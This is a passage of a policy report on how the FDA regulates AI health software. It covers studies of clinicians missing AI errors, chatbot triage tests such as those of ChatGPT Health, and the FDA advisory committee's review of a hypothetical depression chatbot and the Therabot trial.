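The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper did not change the status of chatbots either. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* leaves open whether the ideas in it would need new legal powers. The FDA had received hundreds of comments by early November, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

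### What patients lose without review

Wellness apps and chatbots that escape device review can be released without independent scrutiny. A company may test its product carefully, but it does not have to show the results to the FDA. The agency warns that coverage under its wellness policy does not mean a product has been shown to be safe or effective.

Users may also get less information about the limits of an unreviewed product. DermaSensor's label warns doctors to be cautious when using the device on certain lesions on darker skin. The maker of an unreviewed product might publish a similar warning, but no special controls require it to test for the problem or disclose what it finds.

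Mandatory injury reporting may be the most important safeguard lost when a product falls outside device regulation. A device maker must report to the FDA any deaths and serious injuries that its product may have caused or contributed to. The maker of a chatbot that is not legally a device has no such duty, even if the chatbot misses a suicidal crisis and the user dies. The FDA also does not intend to enforce the reporting rules for low-risk wellness products, even those that are legally devices.

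When the FDA exempts a product because it expects little harm, it receives fewer reports that could show otherwise, so mistaken exemptions are harder to correct. The FDA can bring excluded decision support back under device law, but it needs evidence that serious harm is likely, and the shortage of reports makes that evidence harder to get. Some can come from lawsuits, journalists and researchers, but it tends to cover the most dramatic cases rather than show how often errors occur.

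Companies outside device review can still face lawsuits over defective products or misleading claims. Review does not guarantee benefit, as Lunde's search for trials with patient outcomes showed. But authorized devices have at least gone through some outside checks, and the FDA can require their makers to report problems.

### Access, speed and the cost of review

The practical case for exempting simple products is strong. At its 2025 rate of authorizing AI-enabled devices, the FDA would need about 30 years to review 10,000 mental health apps. Reviewing every relaxation app would leave the agency less time for software that doses insulin or looks for strokes.

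Clear exemptions can also be fairer to small companies. Gonzalez and Newberger say that cautious small firms used to ask the FDA about features like those on large companies' watches and learn that their own products were devices. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that poorly designed rules for generative AI could delay patients' access and discourage investment. A lawyer told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" and that nobody wants to be the first to go through the process.

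Scott Gottlieb, who led the FDA from 2017 to 2019, objects to how the 2022 guidance treats AI in electronic medical records. In *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine* (Gottlieb, 2025), he writes that the guidance could make an AI tool a device simply for combining a patient's test results, scans and consultation notes. Developers might then leave useful features out of their records software to avoid review. He argues that selling the AI separately would be a poor substitute because it works best when it has access to the whole record and fits into the doctor's routine.

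Gottlieb cites a study in which ChatGPT reasoned better than the participating physicians, but giving physicians access to it did not significantly improve their decisions. He thinks this was partly because they had to use it in a separate window. He may be right, but the physicians may also have ignored good advice or been unable to tell it from bad advice. Building the tool into the medical record would make its advice easier to use, whether it was right or wrong.

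Gottlieb would let developers release tools that inform clinicians but do not make autonomous decisions, provided the tools meet FDA criteria for design and validation. The agency would then use data from ordinary care to check whether the tools improve decisions. This is more demanding than a simple exemption, because companies would have to meet standards and someone would have to collect the data. His warning that one AI feature could turn an entire records system into a device seems overstated, since the FDA assesses each software function separately.

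The 2026 guidance addresses part of his complaint by allowing some single recommendations based on a patient's record. Software that analyzes the scans themselves still needs review. Gonzalez and Newberger think the FDA's earlier approach to low-risk software was sometimes too conservative, but they ask whether the agency has now put innovation ahead of patient safety. They are particularly concerned about risk scores and likely diagnoses that nobody has properly validated.

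The exemptions could also weaken companies' incentive to produce evidence. Arnold & Porter expects companies with authorized devices to watch for wellness products that make similar claims without review. If customers can't tell reviewed products from unreviewed ones, a company that paid for a clinical study may lose sales to one that didn't.

The case for exempting software is weaker when patients use it alone. A doctor can check a list of treatments against the patient's record and the guidelines, while someone asking a chatbot about chest pain may have nothing to check the answer against. Patient advocates and ethicists interviewed by MedTech Dive want more oversight of commercial chatbots, and one would include companion chatbots even if their makers don't market them for health. But a ban on medical answers would take information away from people who can't see a doctor. A narrower rule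 could require makers of health chatbots to test them on emergencies and report serious injuries, without making the FDA approve every answer.

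## Whether clinicians and patients catch the software's errors

Prescription status and the exclusion of decision support from device law protect patients only if clinicians notice when the software is wrong. Researchers have tested whether clinicians notice by giving them wrong advice and measuring how much worse their decisions became.

### Physicians who received wrong advice

Qazi and colleagues ran a randomized trial in which 44 physicians worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the suggestions one group received, while the other group's suggestions were error-free. About 70% of participants consulted the model. The group with flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. A 2025 preprint of the trial reported average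 scores of about 73% with flawed advice and 85% with correct advice.

All of the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, so training does not prevent the problem, although the trial can't show whether it helped. The trial also had no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from the second group missing good advice rather than being harmed by bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation that did include a baseline without AI, in which wrong AI advice made 223 healthcare professionals significantly less accurate than they were without advice.

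Errors that researchers insert may be easier or harder to spot than those a model makes by itself. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied a model's own errors. Their tool searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, then answers a question and cites its sources. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions and could revise their answers after seeing the tool's answers and sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

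That average hides what happened when the tool was wrong. The published counts imply the following results for the 736 decisions.

| Physician's first answer | When the tool was right | When the tool was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 467 of 473 ended right | 31 of 48 ended right |
| Wrong | 110 of 171 ended right | 0 of 44 ended right |

The tool was wrong in 92 decisions, and the physicians' final answer was right in 31 of them, about a third. They never corrected the tool on a question they had first got wrong. The tool alone would have been right in 87.5% of the decisions, which is more often than the physicians were when using it. However, these were exam-style questions, and a doctor who can examine a patient has more ways to find an error.

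Error rates in practice also depend on how often the software is wrong, so accurate software can be fairly safe even if its users sometimes follow its mistakes. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomized crossover trial in which pathologists reviewed lung samples with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. Pathologists became less accurate after seeing its output in 32 observations (0.6%), and 12 of those met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error.

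In another pathology experiment, experts estimated what share of the cells in a sample were cancerous, then saw an AI estimate. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that the AI moved them across an important threshold of 25% in only 67 of 560 assessments. Of those changes, 38 turned a correct judgment into a wrong one and 29 corrected a mistake, so on balance the AI's influence on this decision was harmful.

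Earlier experiments found much larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's influence on clinical reasoning, describes one in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The experiment suggests that experience only partly protects radiologists from being misled. It is weaker evidence of how many errors reach patients, because few products on the market are likely to be wrong that often.

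### When clinicians do better with AI

The strongest evidence for combining clinicians with AI comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. According to Lund University, the AI marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two of them read it.

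*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one.

| Result | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
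| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in interval cancers could easily be due to chance, but the trial was large enough to make an increase of more than 18% unlikely. Sensitivity improved significantly without a rise in false alarms. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) also summarizes earlier results, in which radiologists had 44% less reading to do.

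The trial shows that the whole arrangement worked, with at least one radiologist reading every mammogram and a second reading those the AI gave high scores. It doesn't show that radiologists were good at catching the AI's errors, because it didn't measure how often they rejected a wrong mark. The result may not apply to American clinics, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, or to a product that clears scans by itself.

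Physicians diagnosing written cases often fail to benefit from good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians an hour to diagnose up to six cases, with or without access to a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

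More recent trials have been more favorable. *AI Consilium* (2026), a review of this research, describes a second trial by Goh's group in which physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patients' care but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians diagnosed better with AI, whether AI was used for the first opinion or the second. But they did not clearly outperform the AI alone, so it is hard to tell what their review added.

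People who know less have more to gain when the AI is right. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* describes a trial of 68 students. Those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. In one case, about a rare blood vessel disease, 85.3% of the students with the model and none of those without it chose the correct diagnosis. If the model had been wrong about that case, the students would probably have had little chance of noticing.

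### Loss of skill

Clinicians need to keep their own skills to correct the software's errors. In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues examined 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish endoscopy centers. Some took place in the three months before the centers introduced AI to mark possible polyps, and the rest in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

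The doctors were experienced, and the drop in detection appeared within months. They may have come to rely on the AI to direct their attention. But the researchers did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain some of the decline. The study also did not measure how well the doctors worked with the AI switched on. If the AI finds more additional polyps than the doctors have started to miss, patients still benefit as long as it is available.

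The finding still raises a concern about prescription status, which relies on the clinician's independent judgment. If that judgment weakens as clinicians use the software, a manufacturer's pre-release reader study will overestimate how many errors they catch a few years later.

### Members of the public using chatbots

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, studied people using language models without a clinician. They asked 1,298 people in Britain to imagine having the symptoms in a written scenario, such as a sudden severe headache. They randomly assigned each person to one of three language models or to a control group that could use any other source, usually an internet search. Participants named the conditions they thought relevant and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

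The models did very well when they received the whole scenario directly, but less well in conversation with a participant.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full case | Named one while talking to a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The participants' own answers were even worse. At most 34.5% of those using a model named a relevant condition, compared with 47% of the control group, according to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*. About 43% chose the right course of action, with or without a model. The models alone averaged 56.3% on that task, so even perfect communication would have left many people with bad advice.

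The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the participant's first message left out important information, and participants supplied more later in only seven of those. The models' answers were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

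Participants also struggled to choose among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. The conditions in participants' final answers were relevant only slightly more often, at 39%.

The experiment used paid volunteers and common illnesses. A person in real pain might describe it more carefully, or might be too frightened to think clearly. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now out of date. Newer models may ask better questions, but higher exam scores would not prove that they do, because exam scores in this experiment did not predict how well participants did with the models.

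Tests with simulated patients are also an unreliable substitute for tests with real people. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with language models, the models named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real people had. A trial in the records copied by Syfrah would be a more useful update. In it, laypeople give a diagnosis, use either the Chinese language model DeepSeek or a search engine, and then give a diagnosis again.

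### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, tested ChatGPT Health soon after its launch (Ramaswamy et al., *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They entered 60 written cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex. For each case, ChatGPT Health, which then ran on a version of GPT-5 mini, had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department immediately.

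The product recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of 64 responses to emergencies, which covered only two illnesses. It did so in 28 of 32 responses about asthma attacks and five of 32 about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood. In tests of four unmistakable emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, it recommended emergency care in all 128 responses. The product may therefore be reliable when an emergency is obvious but less reliable when the danger lies in how the patient could deteriorate.

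The product also often made the opposite error. It recommended a doctor's visit or more urgent care in 65% of cases where the patient could safely stay at home. This rose to 95% when the case included only symptoms, without test results or vital signs.

Its crisis message for suicidal users was also inconsistent. The message appeared in all 16 versions of a case about a person who had thought of a method of suicide, but in none after the researchers added laboratory results and vital signs.

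OpenAI replied that the test did not reflect how people typically use the product, according to Pulse, a magazine for British doctors. The researchers had told the model to choose one letter and not to ask questions, although asking one is often the best response to an unclear symptom.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the same 60 cases, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used one version of each case and varied the format. In the four cases that produced the 52% figure, the share of responses that were not urgent enough depended heavily on the format.

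| Format | Emergency responses rated not urgent enough |
|---|---|
| Original wording, with a choice of letters | 17% |
| Patient's own style, with a free-text answer | 50% |
| Patient's own style, with a single letter as the answer | 21% |

Every free-text answer counted as a failure was still classed as a recommendation to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Many included advice to be seen the same day and to go to the emergency department if, for example, a blood sugar reading was high. A physician judged 20 of 23 sampled answers safe and disagreed with the original researchers that the asthma case needed the emergency department. The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often the product endangers people. But a patient who has trouble breathing may not follow conditional advice correctly, and neither study observed what patients did.

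Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, and they sent only one message per case. Evidence from actual patients is also limited. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found only four studies, and all four examined rule-based programs rather than learned models.

### Why people miss errors

Automation bias is partly a problem of attention. A clinician who has seen the software get 50 scans right will reasonably spend less time on the next one, which may be the one it gets wrong. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarizes research in aviation and medicine that attributes both over-reliance and failure to verify to how people divide their attention. If carelessness is not the main cause, as this research suggests, telling clinicians to be careful may not help much.

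According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, and junior clinicians and non-specialists more often agree with wrong outputs. Makers sell these same groups software that substitutes for a specialist's opinion.

Time pressure can make errors worse without making them more frequent. In the experiment on tumor cells, experts abandoned a correct judgment for a wrong one about 7% of the time with or without a time limit, but their estimates were further from the truth when hurried.

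Alert fatigue leads people to ignore the software when it is right, which is the opposite of automation bias. Experiments that show participants a few cases in an hour can't measure alert fatigue, because participants don't have time to tire of the alerts.

Missing information limits both clinicians and patients, but a clinician can often obtain it. Doctors learn to ask whether a headache came on suddenly, while a patient may not know that this matters. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* reports a simulation in which the diagnostic accuracy of six language models changed by at most six percentage points when they had to hold a conversation instead of reading the whole case. Accuracy fell markedly when the simulated patients reasoned in a biased way. A patient's theory can also mislead a doctor, but the doctor can examine the patient.

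*What's the Difference?* (2026) points out, in discussing self-diagnosis, that laypeople have few independent grounds for checking an answer. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople and five physicians rated chatbots' answers to patients' questions. The physicians found clear differences in quality between the chatbots, while the laypeople rated them all favorably. With ChatGPT, answers that physicians considered more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand. The groups were very small, but the result fits the British trial, in which participants could not pick out the correct suggestions.

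A chatbot's stated confidence is little help in catching its errors. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), researchers asked the chatbots to rate their confidence in each answer. The rating was "high" 95.6% of the time, including for all 23 responses that underestimated an emergency.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

Most of the remedies are meant to help users judge the software better. Others change how the software works or how many people review the case.

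| Remedy | What happened |
|---|---|
| Training physicians to use AI | Flawed advice still lowered scores after a 20-hour course, as NEJM Clinician reports |
| Explaining the output with images | Biased advice still made clinicians less accurate, in a study by Jabbour and colleagues that *AI Consilium* describes |
| Citing sources | Physicians accepted more correct advice and more wrong advice, as Chanda and colleagues found |
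| Giving the model better triage instructions | GPT-5.3 Instant reached 90% accuracy, up from 74%, in a single run by Fraile Navarro and colleagues |
| Sending high-risk scans to a second radiologist | Screening found more cancers without more false alarms, as Gommers and colleagues found |

Citations are a sensible remedy for the software's errors, but they can backfire. In the dermatology study, when the tool was wrong, physicians kept a correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no support for the tool's answer in its sources, but in only eight of 23 if a source seemed to support it. Physicians judged the sources for themselves, so some may have seen support because they were already inclined to agree with the tool. Still, a real and relevant citation can fail to justify the tool's conclusion, and this is hard to notice without reading the source closely.

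Device law excludes decision support software only if clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations. A list of sources may satisfy that requirement without giving much protection against errors. A better test would be whether clinicians who see the software's explanation reject more wrong recommendations than clinicians who don't see it.

Another plausible remedy is to ask clinicians to decide before they see the software's output, so that they have their own judgment to compare with it. The physicians in the dermatology study decided first and still gave up about a third of their correct answers when the tool was wrong. Everett's trial found benefits whether clinicians decided before or after seeing the output. Deciding first may still help, but it is not enough by itself.

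The Swedish screening trial had the best result, perhaps because it did not depend on one person staying skeptical. The AI directed more of the radiologists' attention to the riskiest mammograms. But this remedy needs a second expert, which a family doctor who prescribes an app rarely has. None of these studies compared the remedies directly, so their results may differ as much because of the tasks as because of the remedies.

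### How much protection a prescriber gives

No trial described here gave the same software to patients with and without a prescriber, so the protection a prescriber provides has to be estimated from studies that each test part of it. These studies suggest that clinicians who read a result catch some of the software's errors but miss many. As a rough range, physicians in the dermatology study overruled about two-thirds of the tool's errors when they already knew the answer, but none when they did not.

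Review is therefore most useful when the clinician has information that the software lacks. A dermatologist can feel a mole and compare it with the patient's other moles. The clinician who overrode Smart Basal's recommendation of no insulin could check the patient's dose log for the cause.

A clinician's review adds much less when the clinician has only the same information as the software and is worse than it at the task. A family doctor who buys a skin-cancer aid because they are unsure about moles can't reliably tell which of its results are wrong. The doctor can still protect the patient without detecting the error by following a fixed rule, such as referring anyone whose mole keeps changing, whatever the device shows.

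A prescriber who never sees the software's output can't correct it, and can protect the patient only by examining them beforehand and following up afterward. That protection may be substantial, since people in the British trial often left out information that a doctor would have asked for, but the experiments on automation bias don't measure it.

The FDA could ask makers to measure how well clinicians catch a device's errors instead of assuming that they do. Reader studies usually report whether clinicians become more accurate on average with a device. The physicians in the dermatology study did, even though they missed two-thirds of the software's errors. If makers also had to report how often the kinds of clinicians named on the label overruled wrong outputs, given a realistic amount of time, the agency could better decide which devices are safe if they require a prescription.

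## Chatbots that could diagnose and treat without a clinician

On November 6, 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee to assess a hypothetical chatbot that treats depression. The committee advises the agency but does not make its decisions, and its 11 members included psychiatrists, a computer scientist and a patient advocate. FDA (2025) first asked about a prescription device, then about using it with less and less clinician involvement until there was none, and then about younger patients.

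| Version of the chatbot | Users | Who makes the diagnosis | Who oversees the treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescription | Adults with major depression who are not in therapy | A clinician | The prescriber |
| Over the counter | Adults who already have the diagnosis | A clinician | Nobody, unless the user arranges it |
| Over the counter, autonomous | Adults with symptoms of depression | The software | Nobody |
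| Over the counter, several conditions | Adults who feel sad | The software | Nobody |
| For minors | People aged 21 or younger | A clinician, in the version members mostly discussed | The prescriber |

### A therapist on prescription

The hypothetical patient has major depression, sometimes cries, and keeps refusing a doctor's advice to see a therapist. The doctor prescribes a large language model chatbot that imitates a conversation with a human therapist. The patient uses it alone at home.

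Committee members thought chatbots that diagnose and treat without a clinician could help people who face a long wait for care. Jessica Jackson, a psychologist, said one could support someone in tears at 1 a.m., according to the transcript of FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025). But members saw serious risks even when a clinician prescribes the chatbot. Omer Liran, a psychiatrist, warned that a model might not recognize an indirect statement about suicide. He also worried about isolation and psychosis, and said many of the studies he had seen did not look for these side effects. John Torous, a psychiatrist who specializes in digital tools, wanted regulators to assume the worst case, a death caused by wrong information, until each chatbot's developer proves otherwise.

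Members wanted trials with a better comparison than a waiting list. Ray Dorsey, a neurologist, suggested giving the comparison group a basic app that recommends exercise and time with family, so that participants might not know which group they were in. Other members wanted makers to measure how well patients function in daily life and count how often the software misses a danger sign. Trials should also include people with several illnesses, because they will use the product. Dorsey wanted a clinician to oversee the chatbot in early trials before anyone tested it without one.

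According to FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), the committee also expected the prescriber to check for other causes of the symptoms, such as substance use or a metabolic condition, and to agree with the patient on a plan in case the symptoms get worse. The app might have a button that connects the patient to human help with one tap.

Meeting all these requests could be very expensive. Tom Maddox, a cardiologist, feared that no product would get through review if the FDA required data on every outcome in advance. He suggested that makers could collect some of the data after release, perhaps in 10% of cases each year.

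### Over-the-counter sale

In the next version, people diagnosed with major depression can buy the same chatbot without a prescription. No clinician has to check whether it suits them or whether they are getting worse.

Wayne Goodman, who chairs the psychiatry department at Baylor College of Medicine, said the proposal would make him "very nervous". He would limit it to people who score below 10 on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. Even then, he was not sure such a score could guarantee that the depression was mild, because patients report their own symptoms. Someone who hides suicidal thoughts could get a low score.

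The committee wanted trials showing that the chatbot works as well without a clinician as with one. Dorsey also wanted years of safety data from thousands of people. He compared the chatbot to condoms, thermometers and home COVID-19 tests, which millions of people use with few obvious injuries. That standard would be hard for a depression treatment to meet, because some people with depression attempt suicide whatever treatment they receive. Only a very large controlled trial could show whether the chatbot made suicide attempts more or less common.

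A seller would also need to verify the buyer's diagnosis. Chevon Rariy, an endocrinologist, suggested that the clinician who made the diagnosis could set up the software after the patient bought it. This would keep a prescription's check that the patient has the right condition, but not the follow-up. Melissa Clarkson, the committee's consumer representative, wanted evidence that the chatbot does not harm people without depression, because a relative might use it on the patient's phone.

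### Diagnosis and treatment by the same software

The autonomous version both diagnoses and treats depression, so a wrong diagnosis can lead directly to the wrong treatment. According to the minutes, published by the FDA, an accurate diagnosis requires ruling out other medical and psychiatric conditions, judging severity and detecting suicidality. The committee concluded that AI systems could not do this reliably at the time.

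Joyce Ho, a computer scientist, was more optimistic about diagnosis than about treatment. She thought a randomized trial showing the software was comparable to human clinicians would probably be enough. The psychiatrists, Goodman and Liran, were more skeptical. Goodman said he knew of no biological marker that can establish whether someone has depression, and Liran warned that software relying on text, voice or video may miss medical causes. Goodman thought an interactive checklist could rule out some of these causes, for example by asking about weight changes and thyroid tests.

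A trial that excludes people with thyroid disease or bipolar disorder could make the diagnosis look easier than it is. The software's diagnoses might then match those of clinicians for every participant and still be wrong for many buyers. The committee also wanted the software to stop or refer the user when its diagnosis was uncertain. Rariy said it should shut down if it could not make a diagnosis, instead of relying on the user to leave.

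Members considered the multi-condition version the riskiest of the over-the-counter products. It would diagnose and treat disorders related to sadness in people who might have no disorder. A grieving widower might be treated unnecessarily, and someone with bipolar disorder might be treated for ordinary depression.

Jackson saw this as a chance to set a standard for products 10 to 15 years away. She wanted several clinical trials, years of data and more than one layer of assessment. She also suggested that pharmacists might check buyers' identification, as they do for the decongestant pseudoephedrine. Clarkson raised the concern that wealthy patients might see human clinicians while people with less money get bots, which better accuracy would not resolve.

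### Younger patients

For patients aged 21 or younger, the committee mostly discussed the prescription version. Dorsey wanted longer follow-up than for adults, because two years of treatment could affect a 14-year-old's development in ways that would not apply to a 40-year-old. Maddox objected to adolescents using a chatbot without a professional alongside, even if it was prescribed. Liran was comfortable with prescribing a chatbot to a child if there was some evidence that it was not harmful, since parents and the prescriber could watch for problems.

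Members wanted large trials involving specialists in child mental health, and different designs for different ages. The software might lock the user out after a set time, such as 20 minutes a day. It should also send the clinician data about the conversations.

That kind of monitoring could discourage some of the young people who most need help. Jackson described students who turn to the internet because they can't get treatment without a parent's consent. A teenager who knows that adults will read the transcript may leave out the most important part. Clarkson did not know whether close parental involvement would make the treatment more or less effective. The minutes record "strong discomfort" with over-the-counter and autonomous use by minors.

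### The Therabot trial

Nicholas Jacobson, a researcher at Dartmouth, also told the committee about a real chatbot, Therabot, which grew out of work his team began in 2019. The team trained an early model on posts from mental health forums. When a user wrote about feeling depressed, its reply included "I just want my life to be over". A second model, trained on transcripts of psychotherapy videos, picked up therapists' clichés, and only about one in ten of its responses was clinically appropriate. For Therabot, the team wrote its own training conversations, based on cognitive behavioral therapy, and checked one another's work.

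The team then ran a randomized trial in 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder. About half used Therabot for four weeks, and the rest went on a waiting list. Among participants with depression, average scores on the PHQ-9 fell by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waiting list. Jacobson told the committee that symptoms of anxiety and eating disorders also improved more with the chatbot. Participants used it for more than six hours on average and rated their relationship with it about as highly as outpatients rate theirs with a human provider.

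These are promising results, but without a sham chatbot the trial can't show how much of the 3.5-point difference came from the therapy itself.

During the Therabot trial, a program identified users who might be in crisis and offered them ways to get help. Members of the research team also monitored every message in near real time and intervened when necessary. The results therefore provide little evidence of how safe the software would be without human supervision. An over-the-counter product with a million users could not easily provide the same supervision.

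### Should a chatbot therapist require a prescription?

Jacobson nevertheless urged the FDA not to rely on prescriptions. He told the committee that most Americans with a mental disorder do not receive even minimally adequate treatment, and that the country has far too few providers. If every patient had to see a provider first, a chatbot would do little to relieve the shortage. He proposed other safeguards, including training data reviewed by experts, tests of how the software handles a crisis, human oversight and audits after release.

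He also warned that strict rules would leave out the general-purpose chatbots many people already use for mental health support. If the FDA scrutinizes only companies that openly offer treatment, other companies have a reason to avoid making medical claims and gathering the evidence to support them.

He also objected to authorizing chatbots for one disorder at a time. Many patients have several related problems, such as social anxiety that leads to heavy drinking, and a therapist would treat them together. He and the committee can both be right, even though the committee thought a product for several conditions carries the greatest risk. A chatbot may need to respond to several conditions to treat patients well, but its maker should still have to show that it can tell the conditions apart.

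Diana Zuckerman, a former therapist who leads the National Center for Health Research, a nonprofit think tank, opposed over-the-counter devices for major depression. She said that suicide risk can increase when a patient starts to improve, and that patients who do not improve may turn to alcohol or drugs. An improving questionnaire score therefore does not prove that a patient is safe.

Zuckerman also rejected the idea that anything is better than nothing. Philip Rutherford, a committee member who works on substance use, thought a chatbot could be better than nothing for the patient in the FDA's example, given appropriate controls. Who is right depends partly on what the patient would otherwise do. The chatbot could be an improvement for someone who would get no care, but not for someone who would eventually have accepted therapy.

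When Goodman refers a patient to a therapist, he generally knows the therapist and expects to hear if something goes wrong. If he prescribed a chatbot, he would want regular feedback from both the chatbot and the patient, so that he could change the "dose" or stop the treatment. Existing prescription apps such as Rejoyn do not always provide this feedback.

A prescription adds little of the safety Zuckerman wants if the prescriber never learns how the patient is doing, but it still causes the delays Jacobson fears. Sending data to a clinician helps only if the clinician has time to read it, and Torous warned against token arrangements in which one provider monitors five million patients.

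For mild depression, a single visit to confirm the diagnosis and set up the software might be a reasonable compromise. Zuckerman's case is stronger for severe depression. The Therabot trial is some of the best evidence for this kind of treatment, and its researchers did not leave patients alone with the chatbot.

### Has the FDA authorized one since?

The FDA does not appear to have authorized a generative AI device for mental health since the meeting. After the agency's August 2026 discussion paper, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. UpDoc's insulin app may be an exception, but it does not treat mental illness.

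In March 2026, the FDA gave breakthrough designation to RecovryAI's generative AI application for patients, according to the Congressional Research Service. This designation gives a maker more help from the agency and priority in review, but not permission to sell the product.

The FDA's TEMPO pilot lets Limbic offer its AI phone therapy without authorization. Innolitics notes that Limbic's therapy agents were tested in a randomized, double-blind evaluation published in March 2026. It is not publicly known exactly what evidence the FDA reviewed before admitting Limbic to the pilot.

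### Activity and the consequence of error

The FDA's discussion paper offers a more general way to compare such products, with one scale for how independently software acts and another for how serious an error could be. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an analysis by Innolitics, a consultancy that works for device makers, describes several of the agency's examples.

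| Example | What the software does | How serious an error could be |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy | Directs the user | Minor |
| Advises whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain | Directs the user | Severe |
| Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Acts by itself | Less severe than in stroke |
| Starts orders for clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke | Acts by itself | Severe |

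Even when a chatbot only gives advice, the harm from a mistake depends on the condition. Wrong advice about poison ivy might leave someone itching for longer, while someone wrongly told to stay home with a heart attack may die. In the strep example, the diagnosis has already been confirmed and the software only has to choose the treatment. But a clot-dissolving drug given for a stroke can cause fatal bleeding if the stroke came from a burst blood vessel instead of a clot.

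A conversation can move along the activity scale. A chatbot might begin by explaining what depression is and, 20 messages later, tell the user to stop taking an antidepressant. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that advice can become more directive by becoming more specific or personal, even without words such as "should". The FDA is therefore interested in both single answers and how conversations realistically develop.

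The FDA may rank software for patients higher than software for professionals because patients are less able to judge whether an output is reliable, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Experiments with laypeople and chatbots support this concern. The agency raises a similar question about generalists using software in place of specialists. A missed heart attack is equally severe whether a patient or a doctor reads the output, but the patient is less likely to catch the error. A separate scale for the chance that someone catches an error would make this distinction clearer.

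On these scales, a prescribed therapy chatbot for major depression already carries severe consequences if it misses a crisis. An autonomous over-the-counter version would probably rank near the top of both scales. But Covington points out that the FDA has not explained how much evidence a device would need at each level.

### Benchmarks first, then patients

According to its announcement, the FDA based its idea for premarket testing on how physicians train and qualify. An exam can't cover every patient a doctor will meet, so medical schools and licensing bodies test a range of skills and then watch the doctor work. Premarket testing similarly can't cover every question users might ask a chatbot that accepts any question.

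The maker would first benchmark the finished product by running it through many test cases. The FDA lists ten areas to test, including whether the software recognizes emergencies, stays within its intended use, indicates uncertainty and works for people who speak different dialects. For a therapy chatbot, a benchmark might include 50 phrasings of the same suicidal thought and measure how many the software recognizes. Refusing too many reasonable requests would also count as a failure.

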